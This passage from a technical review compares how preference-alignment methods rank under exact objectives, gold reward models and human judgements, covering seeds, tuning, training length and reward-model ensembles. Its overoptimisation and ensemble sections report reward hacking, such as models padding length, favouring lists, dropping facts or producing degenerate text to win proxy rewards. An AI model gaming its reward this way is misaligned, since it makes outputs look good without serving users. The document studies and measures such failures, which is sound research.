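Answer format accounts for much of SimPO's rise. When the grader searches the text flexibly for an answer, SimPO drops to fourth at 7 billion parameters with 81.0%, behind DPO (85.0%), IPO (83.1%) and KTO (82.5%) and ahead of supervised fine-tuning (80.3%). The rank correlation between the flexible scores at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters is −0.3, compared with −0.9 under strict grading. Supervised fine-tuning still goes from first at the smaller size to last at the larger. At 3 billion parameters, even the starting model's score depends heavily on the grader, and the strict scores mostly measure formatting.

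The type of training also changed with size. Li updated all of a model's weights up to 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. To check whether this mattered, Li also trained adapters at 3 billion parameters and found almost the same scores. This is some reassurance, but the 3-billion-parameter model mostly failed on format, so a difference in mathematical ability would have been hard to see.

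Finally, each result at 7 billion parameters amounts to a single run. A software bug fed the training data in the same order whatever random seed Li chose, so repeated runs gave identical scores. Li fixed the bug and repeated the runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not at 7 billion. At 1.5 billion, the fix lowered DPO's score by 2.1 points and SimPO's by 4.8, both more than SimPO's 2.0-point lead over DPO at 7 billion.

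Other researchers have found different orders on the same benchmark. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight offline methods on mathematics, tuning each one separately. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, DPO came second on GSM8K at 83.0% and SimPO came last at 78.9%. That study started from the raw pretrained model, whereas Li started from a version that already followed instructions, and the two used different preference data. In *PORT* (2024), which made wrong answers by corrupting digits in correct ones, DPO scored 58.9% on GSM8K, ahead of IPO, ORPO and KTO, but it had the lowest average of those four in Li's test of variants.

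Some of these differences would shrink with more runs, but together they support a modest form of the view. The ranking of methods on GSM8K depends partly on the starting model, the training pairs and how the grader reads an answer, so there is no single GSM8K ranking to compare with human preferences.

### Two sets of human preferences

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) makes the matching comparison between two preference goals, using more than 3,500 training runs. One task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the other was to answer prompts from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Both datasets contain human preferences. For each task, the researchers took a two-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, already fine-tuned for that task, and trained it against a reward model.

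The table lists the 18 methods for which the paper gives win rates against the starting model, measured with the smaller of two reward models. The paper doesn't report a correlation between the tasks, but these figures are enough to compute one. Tied methods each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Method | Summaries (%) | Rank | Helpful/harmless (%) | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
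| IPO | 66 | 1.5 | 48 | 13 | 132.25 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66 | 1.5 | 64 | 2 | 0.25 |
| GRPO | 65 | 3 | 63 | 3 | 0 |
| Best-of-n cloning | 64 | 4 | 52 | 9.5 | 30.25 |
| DPO (online) | 62 | 5 | 67 | 1 | 16 |
| GPO | 61 | 6 | 46 | 14.5 | 72.25 |
| REINFORCE | 60 | 7 | 62 | 4 | 9 |
| DRO | 58 | 8.5 | 52 | 9.5 | 1 |
| RSO | 58 | 8.5 | 61 | 5 | 12.25 |
| PPO | 54 | 10 | 57 | 6 | 16 |
| Actor-critic | 53 | 11 | 55 | 8 | 9 |
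| KTO | 52 | 12 | 56 | 7 | 25 |
| IQ-Learn | 49 | 13 | 51 | 11 | 4 |
| EXO | 48 | 14.5 | 43 | 16 | 2.25 |
| SLiC | 48 | 14.5 | 49 | 12 | 6.25 |
| Policy iteration | 45 | 16 | 46 | 14.5 | 2.25 |
| Path consistency learning | 41 | 17 | 42 | 17 | 0 |
| Deep Q-network | 32 | 18 | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | | 338 |

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 338}{18\times(18^2-1)}=1-\frac{2028}{5814}\approx 0.65$$

Two unrelated rankings of 18 methods would agree this well only about twice in a thousand tries, so these rankings have something in common. But they agree mostly on which methods are bad. Path consistency learning and the deep Q-network, which adapt older ideas from reinforcement learning, take the last two places on both tasks. Among the nine methods that did best on summaries, the correlation between the two tasks is only about 0.2.

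IPO changed the most, from a tie for first on summaries with 66% to 48% on helpfulness and harmlessness, slightly below the model it started from. Each win rate is based on 200 prompts, so an 18-point drop is well outside sampling error. GPO, a general method that includes DPO and IPO as special cases, fell by 15 points. Without IPO, the correlation rises to 0.78, so this one method accounts for a good part of the disagreement.

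The choice of evaluator affected the ranking much less than the choice of task. Spangher and colleagues also give win rates from a seven-billion-parameter reward model, and on each task the two evaluators ranked the methods almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.98. Under the larger evaluator, the correlation between the two tasks is only 0.71. Neither evaluator was a person, and the researchers put their judge's accuracy at only 70%.

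Spangher and colleagues also trained the methods on an exact objective. For summaries, they replaced the reward model with a rule that combined a length penalty with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference text reappears, in the same order, in the model's output. Both rewards used the same prompts and starting model, so this could have directly tested the report's question. For win rates, they report "rough agreement with the ROUGE ordering" and name best-of-n cloning, GRPO, REINFORCE with baseline, DPO and IPO as the strong methods. But they give the rule-based results only as curves, with no win rates, so nobody can compute a correlation from the published figures to compare with 0.65.

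### Settings

A method's rank also depends on how hard someone searched for its best settings. SimPO is a good example. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]-\gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The bracket measures how much more probable the model finds the preferred answer, per token and on a logarithmic scale. Training pushes this gap wider, and the push falls to half its maximum strength when the gap reaches $\gamma/\beta$.

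Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, so the halfway point is a gap of 5, where a typical token in the preferred answer is about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected answer. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried many combinations on mathematics. Their best result at 7 billion parameters used $\beta=20$ and a $\gamma/\beta$ ratio of 0.8, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.2. Li describes the settings for the DPO variants as published defaults, but *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), whose search roughly followed the ranges tried in the SimPO paper, used values of $\beta$ from 2 to 10. SimPO's poor scores on Li's smaller models may therefore be due more to an extreme setting than to a weakness in the method.

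Poor settings can make a method look far worse than it is. ASFT raises the probability of preferred answers and, separately, lowers that of rejected ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a $\beta$ parameter to it, and tuning that parameter raised its win rate on Reddit summaries by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. The tuned ASFT still came last of the eight methods, but only 3 points behind the next.

Some methods are also easier to tune than others. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found that DPO, SimPO and a length-corrected version of DPO scored almost the same at their best settings. At their 75th-percentile settings, DPO did much worse, while the other two still did well. So a laboratory that can run three trials per method might rank them differently from one that can run thirty. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) likewise reports that DPO, IPO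 and SimPO are extremely sensitive to the learning rate, and suggests that earlier papers may have compared new methods with poorly tuned old ones.

Spangher and colleagues tuned every method over the same grid, with three values for each of three settings. For at least 12 methods, the best settings for summaries were not the best for helpfulness and harmlessness. IPO's best learning rate rose tenfold, and the best weight for keeping it near the starting model went from 0.5 to zero. The researchers chose the best runs by ROUGE and reward before computing win rates, and they warn that some models earned high rewards with degenerate text (one answer repeated the fragment "increa" hundreds of times). IPO's fall in the rankings might therefore be partly due to choosing the wrong run.

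Thorough tuning doesn't produce a single order either. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, DPO and SimPO trained the same starting model on the same pairs, and the researchers searched over settings for SimPO. DPO finished one point ahead on average over 11 tests, and led by 7.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. Of two exact objectives, GSM8K would have predicted that chat result, with DPO ahead by 1.6 points, but HumanEval, a programming test, would have predicted the reverse, with SimPO ahead by 1.6. The data matter too. The *Tulu 3* (2024) team, which developed an open family of chat models, tried DPO, SimPO and length-corrected DPO on its own preference data, and only the last improved on the starting checkpoint overall.

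### Random seeds

Training runs that differ only in their random seed still give different models, because the seed determines things such as the order of the training examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed and found a spread roughly twice as large as the error from sampling test questions, the error papers usually report. In Li's corrected runs at 3 billion parameters, DPO scored 16.5% with one seed and 12.4% with another. KTO's only run scored 15.3%, so DPO ranked above or below KTO depending on its seed.

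The effect is strongest when two methods are close and the test is small. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with Cue-GRPO, a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. The paper reports the chance of a correct answer in one try (pass@1) and in 256 tries (pass@256) on AIME, a short and difficult mathematics competition.

| Seed | Cue-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@1 | Cue-GRPO, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@256 |
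|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| 42 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 46.7 | 44.4 |

The variant wins at pass@256 with all three seeds, as expected from its design, but at pass@1 it wins only with seed 42, the seed used in the paper's main experiment. A reader who saw only that run would conclude that the variant is better at pass@1, which the other two runs don't support.

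*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports a similar result from three runs each of GRPO and VC-PPO, a version of PPO. GRPO led on the 2024 AIME problems in the original runs, but VC-PPO led in both repeats. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, however, every VC-PPO run beat every GRPO run, though the smallest gap was only 0.17 points. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), VEPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points on a six-benchmark average in all six paired runs, three at each of two model sizes. Changing the seed can therefore reverse a close result on one small test, but some rankings hold across seeds.

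### Length of training

Methods can also change places as training goes on. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, mostly with mathematics problems that a program could check. They described each run with a curve:

$$R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of held-out problems solved after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the share at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of GPU-hours at which the run reaches half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

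Two of their runs, which differ only in the number of answers per training step, show how the lead can change. With 768 answers, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 2,542, $B$ is 1.92 and the ceiling is 0.610. With 2,048 answers, they are 10,909, 1.70 and 0.645. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the smaller batch has made 79% of its eventual gain and the larger batch only 21%. Given enough time, the larger batch leads by 0.035, more than the 0.02 margin that Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeated runs.

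They found the same problem with published methods, some of which look better on a small budget and worse on a large one. For DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, the ceiling depended on how far a token's probability could rise before the method clipped the update. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised one setup's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger effect than that of most changes to the method. But the higher precision made little difference once they had combined the best choices into a single recipe. In that recipe, DAPO's loss also reached about the same ceiling as their preferred loss, CISPO, though it had trailed CISPO by a wide margin in the earlier setup.

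CISPO's results differ the most between studies. It caps the weight of each token's update instead of discarding tokens whose probabilities have changed too much. Khatri and colleagues found it among the best losses they tried, and it worked equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. In Li's study, a method of the same name used limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipped most of its updates and scored 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, far below the untrained model. Both studies rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The two implementations probably differ in more than the cap, which is a reason for caution about ranking methods by name.

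Khatri's study also contains the best argument against a sweeping version of this view. For stable recipes, a curve fitted to the first half of a run closely predicted the second half, including in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A ranking at one moment may mislead, but a laboratory that records how each method improves can often forecast the later ranking on the same objective. The forecast fails for methods that become unstable, as GRPO did after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

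### Contrasts that last longer than rankings

Those who still trust exact objectives can reply that rankings are unstable mostly among similar methods. Many of the methods whose order changes are offline losses applied to the same pairs of answers, and there is little reason to expect one of them to be best on every task. Rankings of methods that differ more have been more stable. For example, Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO performed worst on both mathematics and open-ended instructions.

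Gorbatovski and colleagues give the clearest evidence for this reply. Four of their methods are pairwise, so the loss depends on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The other four are pointwise and push each answer's score up or down separately. The table compares their Arena-Hard results with average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Type | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
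|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5 | 28.92 | 31.48 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9 | 29.66 | 32.77 |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1 | 29.96 | 32.27 |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0 | 30.17 | 32.78 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3 | 28.37 | 30.81 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2 | 29.36 | 30.97 |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1 | 28.61 | 30.79 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5 | 29.03 | 30.78 |

At 14 billion parameters, the rank correlation between Arena-Hard and mathematics is 0.76, and every pairwise method beats every pointwise method on both. Among the four pairwise methods, the correlation is −0.8. SimPO ranks first of the four on Arena-Hard and last on mathematics, while DPO does the opposite, although the Arena-Hard gaps among the four are close to the margin of error. A laboratory could have used the mathematics results to choose pairwise over pointwise losses, but not to choose among the four pairwise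 losses.

The contrast doesn't appear everywhere. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two groups overlap, and the correlation with Arena-Hard is only 0.31. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90% and 93%, and a pointwise one came first. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the type of loss matters only when a task is of intermediate difficulty for the model. If the task is too easy, every method succeeds, and if it is too hard, the model lacks the capacity to benefit from any of them. If so, results on an exact objective can fail to show a real contrast because of the task's difficulty.

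The advantage of online training has exceptions as well. Li estimates it at about 9 points, compared with about 1 point for the choice of loss function, but the 9-point figure is the gap between SGRPO and DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning, which is also offline, trailed SGRPO by only 3.6 points, and at 0.5 billion parameters SGRPO scored slightly below DPO. GSPO, an online method that adjusts whole answers instead of single tokens, scored only 39.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, well behind DPO. Spangher and colleagues' results can't test whether online training is better, because their version of DPO also collected new preferences during training.

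Their results suggest that an unstable ranking can still help in making a shortlist. The four best methods on helpfulness and harmlessness (DPO, REINFORCE with baseline, GRPO and REINFORCE) were all among the top seven on summaries, so a laboratory that tested 18 methods on summaries and kept the top seven would have kept all four. Choosing only IPO, which tied for first on summaries, would have left it with a model no better than the one it started from.

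## Does the method optimise the true objective or a learned copy of it?

When Quark beat PPO at reducing toxicity, both methods trained on scores from the same classifier that later graded them. A laboratory that wants a more helpful assistant has no true score to train on, so it uses a reward model's estimates, some of which are too high. A strong optimiser will probably find the outputs that the reward model overrates, while a weak one may never reach them, so strong optimisation can help a method win on an exact objective but lose on human preferences. The four views differ first over how often this changes the ranking of methods.

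### Rise and fall against a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a gold reward model in place of people. This six-billion-parameter model, taken from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the labels for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

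The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The size of $\alpha$ determines how quickly optimisation pays off at the start, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the PPO curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The PPO formula probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

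For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of samples and equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$. A thousand samples give about 5.9, and 60,000 give about 10. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on a run with 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. With PPO, $\alpha$ hardly changed with proxy size, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by slowing the decline. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

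Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the share of each extra proxy point that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var(true score)}}{\text{Var(true score)}+\text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. This effect shrinks the gain but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss mostly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

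The ranking of PPO and best-of-n also depends on whether both are stopped early or each is compared at its peak gold score. At matched low proxy scores, best-of-n had the higher gold score, but PPO's gold score later peaked at a higher level. KL divergence isn't a fair common scale either, because PPO's was far larger for the same improvement.

The result for the KL penalty is closer to a failed prediction. At a given KL divergence, PPO reached a higher proxy score with the penalty than without it. If the proxy had been the true objective, the penalty would have looked like an improvement. But it made no measurable difference to the gold score at the same divergence, and its effect was the same as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to their settings.

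DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that win rates rise and then fall.

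### A worked reversal

Two hypothetical methods, A and B, optimise the same reward model. A stops at $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4, and B continues to $d=6$, a divergence of 36. Assume that the gain is $d$ with an exact reward, and that the true gain with a learned reward is $d(1-0.15d)$, the best-of-n curve with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.15$.

| Method | $d$ | Gain with the exact reward | True gain with the learned reward |
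|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | $2\times(1-0.30)=1.4$ |
| B | 6 | 6 | $6\times(1-0.90)=0.6$ |

B easily beats the other method on the exact objective but does worse on the true goal when it has to use a learned reward, even though neither method has changed.

The order depends on how good the reward model is. A beats B when $2(1-2\beta)>6(1-6\beta)$, that is, when $\beta>0.125$. With a slightly better reward model, at $\beta=0.1$, B leads again by 2.4 to 1.6. So a ranking from an exact objective may hold in a lab with plenty of good feedback and fail in one with less.

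The ranking also depends on when training stops. The true gain peaks at 1.67, when $d=3.3$, so B would beat A if its developer stopped training there. But the learned reward is still rising at that point, so it can't be used to detect the peak. The developer would need an independent check, such as human ratings of intermediate versions.

The example simplifies by putting both methods on one curve. Best-of-n could never reach B, because a KL divergence of 36 would take about $10^{16}$ samples per prompt. PPO can reach that divergence, though its gold score declines along a different curve. The closest real case so far comes from Sun and colleagues, whose online methods lost their lead when a fitted reward model replaced the gold model.

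### How much optimisation the feedback can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on what any method can gain from a given amount of feedback. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the allowed KL divergence and $p$ the chance that any one answer is relevant to a new prompt, then

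$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms inside the minimum come from the limit on how far the distribution moves and the limit on the data. Moving a distribution by $K$ can raise the average of a normal variable by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good the information. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a method can at best find the top one among the $2pM$ relevant answers. The highest of $N$ normal values exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

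An exact objective corresponds to unlimited feedback, so only $K$ matters. The limit is then $2.8\sigma$ for method A, which has a divergence of 4, and $8.5\sigma$ for method B, which has a divergence of 36. With 10,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 0.01, the feedback term is $\log 201=5.3$, which leaves A's limit unchanged but lowers B's to $3.3\sigma$. B's limit falls from three times A's to about 15% above it, before any loss from overoptimisation. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise B's limit only to $4.4\sigma$.

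Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 labelled comparisons. The square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, with both clean and noisy labels. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If so, a laboratory with few comparisons would gain little from a method whose main strength is optimising further.

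### Ensembles: what the gold model predicted

Ensembles of reward models are a good test of whether lessons from gold models transfer, because researchers have tried similar ensembles with both gold and human labels. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and combines their scores. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one scores too highly should get a lower score from the others.

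Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining five reward models:

- the mean of the five scores
- the minimum of the five scores
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises answers on which the models disagree

Their gold model was the 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm. The proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and most results come from those with 44 million. They ran the experiments both with the gold model's own labels and with 25% of those labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree.

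With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the mean of the ensemble's scores led to overoptimisation only with noisy labels, while using the minimum or a variance penalty never did. Coste and colleagues explain that when one reward model scores an answer far too high, the mean is still too high, but that score does not affect the minimum.

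With PPO, taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalising their variance reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the gain. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score under PPO with a different family of models, and also found that an ensemble helped.

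A laboratory would have concluded from these experiments that it should use an ensemble and combine the scores cautiously. The first conclusion has held up better than the second.

### Ensembles with human labels

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained their reward models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and of helpful answers, and also tested factual consistency in news summaries. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times. They could then build ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, like those of Coste and colleagues, and more varied ensembles whose members came from different runs.

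All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, yet they often gave the highest score to different answers. When two of the largest models scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the highest score to the same one 40% of the time if their pretraining differed and 57% of the time if it was shared.

The table gives win rates against the starting model for best-of-n with the largest reward models. A still larger reward model, trained on the same human labels, judged the outputs. Best-of-n with a single reward model had a win rate of 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on helpfulness.

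| Combination | Summaries, shared pretraining | Summaries, separate pretraining | Helpfulness, shared pretraining | Helpfulness, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

Every ensemble beats a single reward model, as the gold-model experiments predicted. But the mean comes first in every column, even though it was the only combination that overoptimised in the noisy best-of-n test. The minimum comes last or ties for last in three of the four columns. The gaps between combinations are small, at most 2.4 points. Cautious combinations came out slightly ahead on summaries when the reward models were smaller. Coste and colleagues drew most of their conclusions from models much smaller than even these, so the size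 of the reward models may explain part of the disagreement.

Ensembles also failed to eliminate overoptimisation under reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025, using the smallest reward models on the helpfulness task. The judge's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining. It fell least, from 1.75 to 1.22, with the mean of an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

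They traced some of the failures to errors that every reward model in the ensemble shared, which no way of combining the scores can correct. About 8% of the helpful answers in the human data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which reduced the number of claims that could be false.

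Mathematics allows a check against an exact score. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model according to the average verdict of four language models, three from different developers and the fourth the model being trained. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first but fell with longer training, while the combined reward kept rising. The mix of judges was not varied enough to prevent this, even though they came from several developers.

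### The order of remedies on four base models

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared the three combinations used by Coste and colleagues on four language models, with reward models trained on Anthropic's human comparisons and GPT-4 as judge. The paper proposes a reward model, InfoRM, which is designed to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. It reports how often InfoRM won and lost against each alternative. The table shows InfoRM's wins minus losses in percentage points, so a lower number means a stronger alternative.

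| Alternative | Helpful, Llama 2 | Helpful, Llama 3 | Helpful, Mistral | Helpful, Qwen 2.5 | Harmless, Llama 2 | Harmless, Llama 3 | Harmless, Mistral | Harmless, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 44.6 | 20.4 | 66.9 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Single, with KL penalty | 54.5 | 51.0 | 61.4 | 47.4 | 6.5 | −2.2 | 4.7 | −8.1 |
| Mean | 33.9 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 12.8 | 42.5 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 29.7 |
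| Minimum | 26.3 | 14.5 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| Mean minus variance | 33.1 | 17.1 | 30.1 | 25.3 | 40.5 | 42.3 | 31.3 | 36.5 |

All three ensembles again beat a single reward model without a penalty in all eight columns. The best way to combine the scores depends on the language model. With either of the judge's goals, the minimum beats the mean on both Llama models but does worse on Mistral and Qwen.

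The KL penalty changes rank more sharply. It gives the strongest result of the five on harmlessness with every model, and the weakest or second weakest on helpfulness, possibly because the starting models already gave fairly harmless answers, so staying close to them was safe but left little room to become more helpful. A single ranking of the penalty by a gold model could not have been right for both goals. The table compares methods indirectly, through a common opponent, so small gaps mean little, but the penalty leads on harmlessness by at least 12 points in every column.

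Developers can also update the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate that covering the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model trained for each, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested a related remedy in a more realistic setting, training for clinical counselling and creative writing. It retrained a reward model on exploits that had already appeared, but the reward hacking continued. The new reward model was barely more accurate than the old one, at 78.6% against 78.5%. Adding explicit penalties as new exploits appeared worked better.

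### What a gold reward model leaves out

A gold reward model is itself a neural network and often resembles the proxy. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason their results might not transfer. If both networks score long answers too highly, extra length will raise the gold score even when the answer is no better.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the similarity between the proxy and the model judging it matters. Their largest reward models picked summaries from 64 candidates and scored their own picks 2.88 on average. Other reward models with the same pretraining scored those summaries 2.63, and reward models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. They also found more reward hacking when the judge was PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen the human labels, than when it was a reward model trained on the same labels as the proxies. A gold model that is too similar to the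 proxy will therefore understate overoptimisation, and will tend to rank the methods that optimise hardest too high.

Unlike people, a gold model gives the same pair the same label every time, unless the researcher adds noise. In AlpacaFarm, PPO ranked ahead of best-of-n with noisy labels but not with more consistent ones, so leaving out noise can affect the ranking of methods. Researchers now commonly add noise by flipping a quarter of the labels. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) does this in the experiment meant to reflect practical conditions, with the AlpacaFarm reward model as the gold standard. But random flips do not reproduce systematic errors.

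Labels can also differ from what people want, because a human labeller may prefer an answer that merely looks right. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. This failure can't occur in a gold-model experiment, because an output that satisfies the gold model is good by definition.

### Checks against answer keys and people

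The most direct test would rank several alignment methods with a gold model and ask people to rank the same methods. Recent studies have mostly tested reward models instead, usually holding the alignment method fixed. These studies still indicate how far a gold model can stand in for the real goal.

In mathematics, a learned reward model can stand in very well for the correct answers. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 public reward models using best-of-n with up to 1,024 answers per problem. They measured each model's overoptimisation as the area between its own score curve and the true one, divided by the area under the true curve. They did this once with a strong mathematics reward model supplying the true scores and once with the correct answers. They then compared how well 16 benchmark designs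 predicted the amount of overoptimisation. With one of their two language models, the rankings of the designs under the two versions had a correlation of 0.99.

That agreement depends on choosing a good gold model. Kim and colleagues picked the one whose best-of-64 selections were most often correct. This required an answer key, which doesn't exist for helpfulness.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) comes closer to testing whether such rankings predict human preferences. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO nine times, changing only the reward model that labelled the data. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes. The table shows each trained model's Arena score and its reward model's accuracy at telling correct from incorrect outputs on three kinds of task that a program can check.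 Before DPO, Llama scored 1178 on the Arena.

| Reward model | Arena score | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Following explicit instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 79 | 68 | 62 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 71 | 62 | 57 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 73 | 44 | 64 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 68 | 74 | 62 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 71 | 54 | 58 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 | 70 | 52 | 61 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | 63 | 59 | 54 |
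| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 70 | 58 | 62 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 65 | 49 | 63 |

The rank correlation with the Arena score is 0.81 for mathematics, 0.43 for programming and 0.01 for following instructions. Mathematics was the best predictor of the five subjects in the study. A correlation this high among nine items would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, but picking the best of five subjects afterwards weakens that evidence. Researchers can thus learn a good deal about human preferences from an exact test of a reward model, but only if they choose the right test, and they could not have identified it in advance from the scores alone.

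A reward model's size was a poor guide to how well the model trained with it would score. Nemotron, by far the largest of the nine reward models, produced the lowest-scoring model, slightly below the untrained one, though the difference is within the margin of error. A researcher who chose the largest available reward model as the gold standard might therefore have represented these users poorly. Athene 8B, which Lanchantin and colleagues used for their chat experiments, ranked second.

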